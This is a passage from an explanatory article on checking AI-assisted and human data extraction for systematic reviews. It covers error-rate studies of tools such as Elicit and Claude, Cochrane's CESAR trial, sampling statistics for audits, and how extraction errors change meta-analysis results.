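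These two accuracy figures also give a rough idea of how far a reviewer could trust the values on which Elicit and the people agreed. Elicit was wrong on about 112 values and the people on about 80. As with two models, the result depends on how many of those errors fell on the same values:

| | Independent errors | More shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 15 | 40 |
| Both right | 425 | 450 |
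| Exactly one right | 162 | 112 |
| Accuracy of agreed values, if all shared errors match | 96.6% | 91.8% |

The second column is only an example. Even if the errors were independent, a person would have to resolve at least 162 disagreements, more than a quarter of the table, and up to 15 wrong values would pass without anyone looking at them.

### Elicit's noninferiority trial

In a noninferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method can be and still be acceptable. They accept the method only if the confidence interval rules out a larger shortfall. This avoids treating "no significant difference" as proof of equal performance.

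In an announcement of new features, Elicit cites a randomised noninferiority trial in which its tool had a fabrication rate of 1.0%, matching experienced human reviewers, across 5,100 values. The announcement doesn't say who ran the trial, how much worse than the reviewers the tool could have done and still counted as noninferior, or whether a person checked the tool's values before scoring. Without that last detail, readers can't tell whether the result applies to the tool alone or to the tool combined with a human check.

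A tool could also fabricate data at the same rate as people and still leave out far more. Elicit separately reports 96% accuracy for methods, participants and interventions, but the announcement includes no accuracy figure for outcomes.

### A test with a newer model

The 2026 protocol mentioned above describes a comparison much like the six-review study, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one team, a person will extract data from 100 trials in children and a second person will verify it. In the other, a person will prompt Claude to extract data from the same trials and a second person will verify its answers. Both teams will use a form with 70 items per trial, and the AI-assisted team will also give Claude the relevant supplementary files. The protocol was posted in June and contains no results.

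*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* specifies that the adjudicator won't check values on which the teams agree, and that accuracy will be calculated from the disagreements alone. The results will therefore look much worse than those of the six-review study even if the teams do equally well. If Gartlehner and colleagues had calculated accuracy that way, they would have reported about 61% for the AI-assisted group and 52% for the human-only group, instead of 91% and 89%.

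The researchers will also upload some of Claude's extractions again and ask it to verify them against the papers. If it misses errors, they will point it to the cells that need correcting and see whether it does better. The first step tests whether a model could replace the human checker. The second step is less relevant to an ordinary review, because nobody knows in advance which cells are wrong.

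None of these studies compares AI-assisted extraction with the double extraction that Cochrane requires for outcome data. In the trials of human extraction described earlier, the error rate was 1 to 3 percentage points lower with double extraction than with verification. In the six-review study, extraction that started from Claude's draft was 2 percentage points more accurate than human extraction with verification. AI-assisted extraction might therefore be about as accurate as double extraction, but this is only a rough guess because the studies used different papers and different rules for counting errors.

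### Cochrane's platform study

Cochrane is now testing AI tools in its own reviews through the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR) project. One reason is that reviewers often don't know how well a tool works. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool, but many had later stopped using it. The most common barrier was a lack of information about the tool's performance.

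*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is a protocol for a study based on platform trials, which compare several treatments with one shared control group. Researchers can drop a poor treatment or add a new one without starting again. In CESAR, AI tools take the place of treatments, and the control is the usual human-only process. The study covers data extraction and the selection of papers, first from abstracts and then from full texts.

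The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Cochrane keeps the other shortlisted tools in a ranked queue so it can add one if either of the first two does badly. This should help with a problem in the six-review study, whose models were out of date by the time it was published.

In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner describes the plan in more detail. The researchers will use 10 to 15 updates of existing Cochrane reviews over six to eight months and allocate the tools at random. They will compare the conventional process with both a semi-automated and a fully automated version of each task. For extraction, the fully automated results should show how many errors a tool makes alone, and the semi-automated results should show how many remain after people have been involved. Comparing the two could measure what the human check adds, which the error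 rates in the six-review study can't.

The researchers will measure:

- Recall and precision.
- The time from starting a task to having verified output.
- How usable people find each tool.
- How much recall varies when they repeat a fully automated task ten times in one day.
- How errors affect the meta-analyses and the reviewers' ratings of how certain the evidence is.

A review team can stop using a tool for extraction if the tool crosses any of four thresholds. The next table lists these thresholds alongside the results of the six-review study.

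| | Estimate that would stop a tool | Upper confidence limit that would stop a tool | Claude with a human check | Human-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 90% | Below 98% | 89.4% (88.6–90.1) | 86.5% (85.7–87.3) |
| Major errors | Above 3% | Above 2.5% | 2.5% (2.2–2.8) | 2.7% (2.4–3.1) |

Both methods would fall short of CESAR's sensitivity thresholds, and human-only extraction would fall short by more. The thresholds come from a survey of what people expect of AI in evidence synthesis, and those expectations are higher than the sensitivity trained reviewers achieved in real reviews. A tool could therefore fail under CESAR even if it finds more of the data than the people it would assist.

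The rule for major errors is less clear. Gartlehner describes the upper confidence limit as the most optimistic estimate, which is true for sensitivity, but for an error rate the most optimistic estimate is the lower limit. Both groups in the six-review study would fail if the rule uses the upper limit and pass if it uses the lower one.

Gartlehner leads CESAR. He also works at RTI International, a research institute, and discloses that it bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal ties to either tool's maker. The Cochrane Collaboration and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, fund the study. No results appear to be public yet.

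## How many values to check

A review that extracts 60 values from each of 50 papers has 3,000 values to check. At a minute per value, this would take one person 50 hours, so many teams do a spot check instead. Suppose a team checks 300 values and finds 12 errors, or 4%. It can correct those 12, but about 108 of the other 2,700 values (4%) are probably wrong too. A spot check is therefore mainly useful for estimating the error rate, so the team can decide whether to use the table, check all of it or change the extraction method.

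The estimate is sound only if the sample is random. In a trial of COVID-19 treatments, hospitals at first chose which patients' records the monitors would compare with the originals, according to *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*. A hospital could pick its tidiest records, just as a reviewer could pick the clearest papers, so it is safer to let software draw the sample.

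### A sample with no errors

Suppose 60 of the 3,000 values in a table, or 2%, are wrong. Each randomly chosen value has a 98% chance of being right, so a random sample of 50 values has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no errors.

To see how high the error rate could be after a clean sample, find the rate *p* at which a sample of *n* values would be clean only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

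The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. The exact 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9% for 60 clean values and 1.0% for 300. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, applies it to proofreading. After 20 pages without a typo, up to 15% of pages could still have one.

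The upper limit is a poor estimate of the error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious estimate in later calculations can backfire. They recommend combining the sample with what people already know. If a team's earlier checks of the same model on similar papers found 5 errors in 100 values, and the new sample of 60 has none, the combined rate is 5 in 160, or 3.1%. This is a more realistic estimate than the new sample's 0% or its upper limit of 4.9%.

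### A sample with some errors

When a sample of *n* values contains *k* errors, the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a range for the true rate. The lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit *p*ᵤ is the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

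If 4 of 100 checked values are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. At an error rate of 9.9%, the chance of finding 4 or fewer errors in 100 values is 0.025, the sum of the chances of finding 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 errors (0.0000 + 0.0003 + 0.0017 + 0.0062 + 0.0166). Spreadsheets can calculate both limits with the inverse beta function.

| Errors found | Values checked | Observed rate | 95% interval |
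|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4% | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| 8 | 200 | 4% | 1.7% to 7.7% |
| 12 | 300 | 4% | 2.1% to 6.9% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 4% | 2.9% to 5.4% |

Ten times as many checks make the interval only about 3.5 times narrower. To plan a sample, a team can guess the error rate *p*, choose a margin of error *w*, and use the approximation

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

For an expected rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, *n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 456. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many values, about 1,825.

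### Errors that gather in a few papers

These formulas treat each value as an independent draw. Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008), in *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, assumed the same when they planned their audits, because nobody had a model of how errors are distributed in trial data. But errors often share a cause. *The impact of data quality and source data verification on epidemiologic inference* describes an HIV research site where many blood test dates were wrong because of how staff had been trained to enter them. In a review, one confusing results table can cause a dozen errors in the values extracted from that paper.

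If one value in a paper is wrong, the others are then more likely to be wrong too, so checking them adds less information than checking values elsewhere. The intra-paper correlation *ρ* measures this. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if every paper is either entirely right or entirely wrong. When a team checks *m* values in each paper, the variance of the estimated error rate is larger than it would be for independent values by a factor called the design effect:

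$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \text{effective sample size} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

With 20 values from each of 15 papers and a within-paper correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 300 values are then equivalent to 300 / 2.9 = 103 independent ones. Finding 12 errors in the 300 values would give an interval of roughly 1% to 10%, about the same as finding 4 errors in 100 independent values. If all 300 values were independent, the interval would be 2.1% to 6.9%.

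The same 300 checks are worth more if they cover more papers:

| Papers | Values per paper | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper limit if no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 6.9 | 43 | 6.7% |
| 15 | 20 | 2.9 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 60 | 5 | 1.4 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |

The figures assume that the review has many more papers than the sample. If the review has only 50 papers, a sample from 15 of them does somewhat better than the table suggests, because it already covers 30% of the papers.

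The 0.1 is only an example, and a team can estimate the design effect from its own check. Suppose 5% of the 300 values are wrong. If errors were independent, the error rates of the 15 papers would have a standard deviation of about √(0.05 × 0.95 / 20) = 4.9 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 8.3 points, the design effect is about (8.3 / 4.9)² = 2.9. This figure is rough because there are so few papers, but if one paper has half the errors, the sample clearly gives a less precise estimate of the error rate than 300 independent values would.

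### Whole papers or scattered cells

Sampling whole papers saves time, because the checker has to open and understand each paper only once. The checker can also list each paper's groups, outcomes and time points and find any that the model left out. The disadvantage is the high design effect.

Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013) sampled whole records to check data from the ProtecT trial of prostate cancer treatments, as reported in *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*. Two experienced data managers re-extracted the data of randomly chosen participants, about 7% at each site, without seeing the original forms. They completed 639 forms from 161 participants' records, which took 51 minutes per participant, or about 137 hours in total.

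Those records were 90% of the ones they had requested. If the missing 10% were the messiest, the estimated error rate would be too low. A review has the same problem when a sampled paper's supplement is unavailable. The checker should report such a paper as unchecked instead of replacing it with an easier one.

Checking cells scattered across many papers gives a more precise estimate of the error rate than checking the same number from a few papers, but the checker spends more time opening papers. The sample has to include "not reported" cells to find omissions, and even then it can't reveal a treatment group that has no row in the table.

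Teams can sample filled and empty cells separately, as long as they weight each group's error rate by its share of the table. Suppose a table of 1,000 cells has 630 filled cells and 370 marked "not reported". The checker looks at 50 of each and finds 2 wrong filled cells (4%) and 10 false "not reported" entries (20%). The estimated overall error rate is 0.63 × 4% + 0.37 × 20% = 9.9%. Dividing 12 errors by 100 checks would give 12%, which is too high because empty cells make up half the sample but only 37% of the table.

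A practical compromise is to check a few filled and empty cells in as many papers as time allows, and to look through each of those papers for missing groups and time points. The team should report missing rows separately, because a count of cells doesn't include them.

### Accepting or rejecting a table

Sometimes a team needs a decision more than an estimate. In acceptance sampling, they fix two numbers in advance: the number of values to check, *n*, and the largest number of errors they will accept, *c*. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of accepting the table is

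$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

One plan is to check 80 values and accept the table if at most 2 are wrong. If 5% of the table's values are wrong, the chances of finding 0, 1 and 2 errors are 0.017, 0.070 and 0.145, so a reviewer using this plan would accept the table 23% of the time. The next table compares this plan with two others.

| True error rate | Check 59, accept 0 errors | Check 80, accept up to 2 | Check 200, accept up to 5 |
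|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 95% | 98% |
| 2% | 30% | 78% | 79% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1% | Almost 0% |

The strict plan in the first column rejects nearly all tables with 5% errors, but it also rejects 45% of those with 1%. A team has to check more values to accept most good tables and still reject most bad ones.

The method comes from manufacturing. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone System studied how many items an inspector needed to sample from a batch, and by 1927 he and Harry Romig had developed tables giving the number, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*. The US military adopted the method during the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* gives the example of bullets, which can't all be tested because none would be left to ship. Military tables from the 1940s led to a common US standard in 1950,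 and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a version in 1974, according to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*.

The last military edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), lists "data or records" among the things inspectors can sample. ISO's table, which QCADVISOR (2023) reproduces, also includes the plan with 80 values. Under the usual level of inspection, a batch of 501 to 1,200 items requires a sample of 80. Accepting a batch with up to 2 errors in the sample corresponds to an acceptance quality limit of 1%, which means that if a supplier's batches average no more than 1% errors, most of the batches will be accepted.

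These limits are for a continuing series of batches, in which repeated rejections lead to stricter inspection. Most reviews produce a single table, and the acceptance quality limit can be misleading for a single batch. The Department of Defense advises looking at how often a plan would accept a bad batch instead. The plan with 80 values would accept 10% of tables with a 6.5% error rate. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) offers separate plans for isolated batches, based on the level of poor quality that the buyer wants to reject.

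Passing an acceptance test also doesn't establish a low error rate. If the checker finds 2 errors in 80 values, the table passes, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.3% to 8.7%. A team that accepts a table this way should publish the interval along with the decision.

### How clinical trials audit their data

Clinical trial data managers have long used samples and error thresholds to check their data. Staff copy the data from a source document, such as a patient's chart, to a form and then into a database. An auditor compares a sample of the database with the forms or the original charts.

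*Measuring Data Quality* (2023), a chapter of the Society for Clinical Data Management's guide to good practice, defines the error rate as the number of errors divided by the number of fields inspected, often multiplied by 10,000. It gives these popular limits:

| Type of data | Errors per 10,000 fields | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 50 | 0.5% |
| Critical variables | 0 to 10 | 0% to 0.1% |
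| Noncritical variables | 20 to 100 | 0.2% to 1% |

US federal regulations set no minimum number of values to check, so each organisation chooses its own. The guide recommends checking every value, rather than a sample, for variables critical to a trial's results. SWOG, a US cancer trial network, audits each participating institution at least once every three years and concentrates on data that could affect the main results.

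The guide also warns that the error rate depends on which fields are counted. Suppose two companies inspect the same database and both find 10 errors. One counts 100,000 fields, including study and site numbers that the software fills in automatically. The other leaves those out and counts 50,000, so its error rate is twice as high. A review team could similarly lower its error rate by counting every paper's title and year as checked values.

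Nahm and colleagues explain in unusual detail how they chose their sample size. They audited 24 sites in four trials of addiction treatment. They assumed an error rate of 50 per 10,000 fields and wanted a margin of 20 per 10,000, so they needed about 3,400 fields per site. Because they needed only an upper limit, the planning formula above gives the same figure with 1.645 in place of 1.96: 1.645² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.002² = 3,366. They audited at least 3,500 fields early in each site's recruitment and planned to audit another 3,500 later.

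The average error rate was only 14.3 per 10,000. One trial had a significantly higher rate than the others, which the team traced to a single site. The team corrected isolated errors one at a time, but when an error had a cause that could have produced others, they searched the whole database for similar cases.

An upper confidence limit above 50 errors per 10,000 fields was not enough reason by itself to audit a site again. A site with 15 errors in 3,500 fields, or 43 per 10,000, would therefore pass, although its exact confidence interval runs from 24 to 71. To be confident that the true rate is below 50, an auditor has to check that the upper limit is below 50.

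Reviewers shouldn't simply adopt a limit of 0.5%. Much of the clinical evidence behind it comes from audits that compared databases with forms, which staff only had to retype. Nahm and colleagues found an average error rate of 0.14% in published audits of this kind and 9.76% in audits against original records. A later meta-analysis, *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, found an error rate of 6.57% when people extracted data from medical records and 0.29% when one person typed in data from forms.

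Extraction from papers is closer to the first task. The human and AI-assisted tables in the six-review study had error rates of 9% to 11%, so both would fail a 0.5% limit. Even a nearly perfect table would be hard to certify, because the team would have to check about 600 independent values without finding an error.

A team checking extracted data can reuse audit categories more easily than audit thresholds. *Measuring the Quality of Observational Study Data* reports an audit in an HIV research network that used separate codes for correct values, minor errors, major errors, values left blank and "sourceless" values, which are in the database but not in the records. In an extraction table, blank values correspond to omissions and sourceless values to fabricated ones. Without separate codes, a team couldn't tell a table with many small rounding differences from one with many made-up numbers.

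### When the checker misses errors

All these formulas assume that the checker finds every error in the sample. If they find only a share *d* of the errors, the observed rate will be too low by that factor. With 4% observed and 80% detection, the estimated true rate is 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%. A checker may also mark correct values as wrong. If they do this to a share *f* of correct values, the full correction is

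$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{d - f}$$

With *f* = 1%, the same check gives (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 3.8%. Rechecking every reported error against the paper should remove most false alarms, so the simpler formula is usually enough.

The limits of the interval need the same correction. For 12 errors in 300 values, a detection rate of 80% changes the interval from 2.1%–6.9% to 2.6%–8.6%. The real uncertainty is larger, because a detection rate measured with planted errors is also an estimate. If the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, an observed error rate of 4% could mean a true rate of 4.7% to 6.7%, before any allowance for sampling.

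Missed errors also make a flawed table more likely to pass an acceptance plan. If 5% of a table's values are wrong and the checker catches 80% of errors, the checker will find errors in about 4% of the values checked. Under the plan to check 80 values and accept up to 2 errors, the table then passes 37% of the time, compared with 23% if the checker caught every error.

People who audit clinical data rarely know what share of the errors they catch. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a review of studies on checking trial data against its sources, found no absolute measure of how accurate the checking is. It warns against reducing the amount of checking without knowing how many critical errors go undetected.

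Two checkers can also report similar error rates without finding the same errors. In *Self-audits as alternatives to travel-audits for improving data quality*, HIV clinics audited their own data and a visiting team audited the same 8,919 entries. The clinics judged 93% of the entries correct and the visitors 92%. But among 12 dates of death, the visitors found 4 errors and the clinics found none. Similar overall rates therefore give little reason to trust either checker's result for a particular column.

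### Checking in stages

A very good or very bad table often shows itself early. In a double sampling plan, the checker starts with a small sample and draws a second only if the first is inconclusive. The Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) is meant to reject batches with 10% or more defects at least 90% of the time. For a batch of 401 to 10,000 items, it works like this:

1. Check 34 items. Accept the batch if there are no errors and reject it if there are 4 or more.
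2. If there are 1, 2 or 3 errors, check another 34.
3. Accept the batch if the two samples have 3 errors or fewer in total. Otherwise, reject it.

If 10% of the values are wrong, the plan accepts the table about 9% of the time. If only 1% are wrong, it accepts the table more than 99% of the time and requires 44 checks on average instead of 68. These figures again assume independent errors, so the 34 values should come from as many papers as possible.

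The team must set the stopping rule before looking at any results. If they keep drawing new samples until one looks good, they will eventually accept a bad table by chance. A trial protocol, *Effectiveness of a physiotherapist-led triage and treatment service on WAITing time*, partly guards against this by lowering the error limit for each new sample. Staff check 10% of the survey data typed into the database. If more than 10% of that sample is wrong, they check another 10% of the data with a limit of 9%, then another with a limit of 8%, and so on until a sample passes.

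The falling limit makes each new sample harder to pass, but the samples are judged separately. Suppose each contains 100 independent values and the true error rate is 12%. The first sample has a 33% chance of passing. If it fails, the second has a 23% chance, and if that fails, the third has a 14% chance. The chance of passing by the third round is 1 − 0.67 × 0.77 × 0.86 = 56%, even though the error rate is above the original limit of 10%. The staff correct the errors they find, but most errors would remain after 300 of the 1,000 values were checked. Pooling the samples would give a better estimate and make it less likely that the data pass by chance.

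### After the prompts change

A check often leads the team to rewrite its prompts. Suppose the team finds 12 errors in 300 values, adds a clearer definition of the time point to the prompt, and runs the extraction again. The model now makes 3 errors on the same 300 values. The error rate for the whole table is probably higher than 1%, because the team used errors from those papers to revise the prompt. When Lagisz and colleagues tested 70 successful Elicit prompts on new papers, only 48 passed again.

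A new prompt can also introduce errors in cells that were previously right, so the team needs a fresh random sample, preferably from papers that weren't used to rewrite the prompt. They shouldn't pool it with the earlier sample, which measured the old prompt's error rate.

Manufacturers follow the same principle. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) covers batches made by one producer with one production process, and inspectors must apply it separately to each process. In data extraction, a new prompt, model or PDF converter could count as a new process. A commercial tool may change its model without the reviewers doing anything, so they should record the version and date of each run. If the tool changes partway through the review, they need separate samples of the values extracted before and after the change.

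### Checking a fixed 10% or 20%

Many reviewers choose a percentage to check rather than a fixed sample size. *A bespoke rapid evidence review process engaging stakeholders*, an account of the Wales COVID-19 Evidence Centre's work, lists double extraction of 10% as a shortcut for rapid reviews. *Performing rapid reviews* cites a study in which 41% relied on a single extractor and another 25% had a second person verify a sample.

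A fixed percentage gives very different precision in small and large tables. The margin of error for *n* values from a table of *N* is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\times\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The last fraction allows for the part of the table that the team has checked. It matters only when that part is large. At 10% it narrows the margin by about 5%, and at 20% by about 11%. For a true error rate of 5% and independent errors, the margins are:

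| Values in the table | Values checked | Percentage checked | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | ±4.1 points |
| 3,000 | 300 | 10% | ±2.3 points |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 10% | ±0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | ±2.1 points |
| 30,000 | 300 | 1% | ±2.5 points |

The margin of error depends mainly on how many values are checked, rather than on their share of the table. Checking 10% of the values gives a margin of 4.1 percentage points for a table of 1,000 values and 0.7 for a table of 30,000. Checking 300 values gives a margin of 2.1 points for the smaller table and 2.5 for the larger one. Similarly, the first sample in the Department of Defense's double sampling plan is 34 items for a batch of 401 and only 52 for a batch of more than 100,000.

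A percentage rule works worst for small reviews. With ten papers of 60 values each, a 20% check covers two papers. If the intra-paper correlation is 0.1, those 120 values count as about 17 independent ones, and finding no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of up to roughly 16%. A team with ten papers would do better to check every value.

The clinical data guide lists two common rules for sample size, 10% of a study's population or one more than the square root of the population. For a trial with 10,000 participants, the first gives 1,000 and the second 101. Neither rule is based on the precision the team needs, although the guide's minimum standard calls for statistically appropriate samples.

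Guidance on rapid reviews doesn't generally support checking only a sample of the extracted data. For choosing studies, *Rapid Reviews*, a 2026 tutorial, recommends that two people screen a share of the records, such as 20%, and that one person screen the rest if the two agree closely enough. For data extraction, it recommends that a second reviewer verify the first one's work, and it doesn't mention sampling. According to *A QuESt for speed*, Cochrane's interim guidance also called for a second reviewer to check the extracted data for accuracy and completeness.

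A 10% sample can still help identify difficult columns. *Epidemiology and Reporting Characteristics of Systematic Reviews of Biomedical Research* extracted 88 items from each of 300 reviews. Two people independently extracted data from a random 30 reviews and disagreed at least once on 42 items. One researcher then verified those 42 items in all 300 reviews. The other 46 items weren't necessarily accurate, because by the formula for a clean sample, an item with no disagreements in 30 reviews could still have a disagreement rate of up to 9.5%.

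## Which errors change a review's conclusion, and how to aim checks at them

A review can reach the wrong conclusion even when few of its extracted values are wrong, because its main result may depend on a few dozen cells in a table of thousands. One mistake in those cells can matter more than a hundred elsewhere.

### Two wrong cells in 200

Suppose a review combines five trials with 100 people in each group, and every trial has a standardised mean difference of 0.2 in favour of the treatment. The variance of a standardised mean difference *d* is roughly

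$$\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_2)}$$

Each of these trials has a variance of 0.0201, so each has a weight of 1 / 0.0201 = 49.8. The weighted average from the first section gives a pooled estimate of 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.32. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) calls this method a fixed-effect meta-analysis.

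Now suppose a model enters one trial's standard errors as standard deviations. With 100 people per group, a standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so that trial's effect becomes 2.0. Its variance rises to 0.03 and its weight falls to 33.3:

$$\frac{4 \times 49.8 \times 0.2 + 33.3 \times 2.0}{4 \times 49.8 + 33.3} = 0.46$$

The pooled estimate has more than doubled, and its confidence interval, 0.33 to 0.59, excludes the correct answer. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies between trials. With the common DerSimonian–Laird method, it gives a pooled estimate of 0.55 and an interval of −0.07 to 1.17. The reviewers would then report no clear evidence of a benefit, although the correct data show one.

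If the table has 40 cells per trial, or 200 in total, the 2 wrong cells are an error rate of 1%. A random check of 20 cells would miss both errors 81% of the time (180/200 × 179/199), and the team would have to check 155 cells to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But only 30 cells enter the pooled estimate: the mean, standard deviation and number of people for two groups in each of the five trials. Checking those 30 would cover both errors. If the table instead had 20 wrong entries in fields such as country or funding source, the error rate would be 10%, but the pooled estimate would still be 0.20.

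### Errors in published meta-analyses

A training exercise from Cochrane uses a real case much like this example. One trial's result lay far from the others, and I² was 96%. I² estimates how much of the variation among trial results reflects real differences between the trials rather than chance. The reviewers attributed the odd result to the timing of the assessment and lowered their rating of the certainty of the evidence. The real cause was that they had entered standard deviations as 0.08 instead of 0.8.

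An error can also make trials look more consistent than they are. In the telemonitoring meta-analysis described earlier, the reviewers had swapped one trial's hospital admissions for heart failure between the two groups. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* gives both versions of the result:

| | Risk ratio (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|
| As published, with the counts swapped | 0.73 (0.62 to 0.87) | 0% |
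| Corrected | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.93) | 46% |

The paper's separate list of published I² values also has 0% for this outcome, which confirms that 0.73 is the uncorrected figure. Telemonitoring still reduces admissions after the correction, so the main conclusion doesn't change, but the claim that the trials agree is less well supported. The swapped trial apparently matched the others only because of the swap, so a reader looking for outliers would have had no reason to open that trial's paper.

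The best evidence on how often errors change results comes from Xu and colleagues, who recalculated 288 meta-analyses of side effects. They had to leave out another 266 with errors because those included numbers they couldn't trace to any source.

| Change after correction | Meta-analyses, out of 288 |
|---|---|
| Effect changed by at least 20% | 37 (12.8%) |
| Effect changed by at least 50% | 13 (4.5%) |
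| Effect changed direction | 10 (3.5%) |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 19 (6.6%) |

Ten of the 19 became significant and nine stopped being significant, so errors had masked effects about as often as they had created them. In one meta-analysis, an apparent serious harm disappeared when the odds ratio (the odds of a side effect with one treatment divided by the odds with the other) fell from 3.82 (interval 1.27 to 11.45) to 0.93 (interval 0.63 to 1.37).

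Small extraction errors matter more when events are rare. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 people in each group, where two people died in one group and one in the other. If an extractor records one death instead of two, the relative risk drops from 2 to 1. Undercounting by one would hardly matter in a group with 40 deaths.

Sometimes every extracted number is right but the reviewers count people twice. Xu and colleagues found a meta-analysis of severe rash that included two publications of the same trial as separate trials. In a meta-analysis of telemonitoring for high blood pressure, the reviewers compared two treatment groups from one trial with the same control group and entered both comparisons, so the trial's 730 participants counted as 977. Comparing each number with its source paper would miss these errors, so the check also has to cover which trials and groups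 the reviewers put into the calculation.

Most errors leave a review's conclusion unchanged. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* repeated the first meta-analysis in each of ten reviews. Half were not fully replicable, but none differed meaningfully from the original. With only ten reviews, the true rate of meaningful differences could be as high as 26% and produce that result. By the same definitions, fewer than 10% of Xu and colleagues' meta-analyses were meaningfully different, and Jones and colleagues found no changed conclusions in their older checks. Harmful errors are a small minority, so random checks are an inefficient way to find them.

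### How far an error could move the result

If an error changes one trial's effect by *δ* but not its weight, the pooled estimate moves by *δ* times that trial's share of the total weight. In the five-trial example, each trial's share is 20%. If the weight changes too, software can recalculate the meta-analysis. The next table shows what several mistakes in a single trial would do.

| Mistake in one trial | That trial's effect | Pooled estimate (95% interval) |
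|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) |
| 106 people in one group instead of 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) |
| Trial left out as "not reported" | – | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.34) |
| Mean from the wrong time point, off by a quarter of a standard deviation | −0.05 | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.27) |
| Groups swapped | −0.20 | 0.12 (−0.004 to 0.24) |
| Standard errors entered as standard deviations | 2.00 | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.59) |

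Swapping the groups in one of the five trials is enough to remove statistical significance. Leaving a trial out doesn't change the estimate here, but only because all five trials have the same effect. If the missing trial had found no benefit, leaving it out would have raised the estimated benefit.

In a targeted check, the team first checks every value that enters a main pooled estimate, including the numbers behind any calculated value. They also check every "not reported" in the outcome columns, since a wrong one could leave a whole trial out of the analysis.

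They then rank the remaining cells by how far a plausible error would move a result. These cells include secondary outcomes, the characteristics used to divide trials into subgroups, and the risk-of-bias ratings used to exclude trials from a sensitivity analysis. For each cell, software can introduce errors that models are known to make, such as swapping groups or adding one event, and record the largest change in the result. The team multiplies that change by the chance of an error to get a score. A cell with a 2% chance of an error that would move the estimate by 0.26 scores 0.0052. One with a 20% chance of an error that would move it by 0.01 scores 0.0020, so the team should check the first cell before the second.

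Checking the trial with the biggest weight works well for finding errors when reviewers pool plain mean differences, but it can miss them when they pool standardised differences. Kanellopoulou and colleagues advise peer reviewers to check the study with the biggest weight against its report, or to pick a study at random. With plain mean differences, a misread standard error, as in the knee trial, multiplies the trial's weight by 100, giving it 96% of the total in a set of five similar trials. With standardised differences, the faulty trial in the example has the smallest weight of the five, at 14%, because the variance grows with the effect.

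An error can also make an important trial look trivial. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm, and an extractor mistakes its standard deviations for standard errors and multiplies them by √100. In a meta-analysis of mean differences, the trial would have a hundredth of its proper weight, and ranking trials for checking by their current weights would place it last. The ranking should therefore use the weight a trial would have if its numbers were different, such as the weight normal for its sample size.

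Another test that takes little work is to recalculate the result with each trial left out in turn. In the example, leaving out the faulty trial returns the estimate to 0.20, while leaving out any other single trial gives 0.53. The test might not expose the telemonitoring error, because a wrong result that agrees with the other trials moves the estimate very little.

### Why surprising values aren't enough

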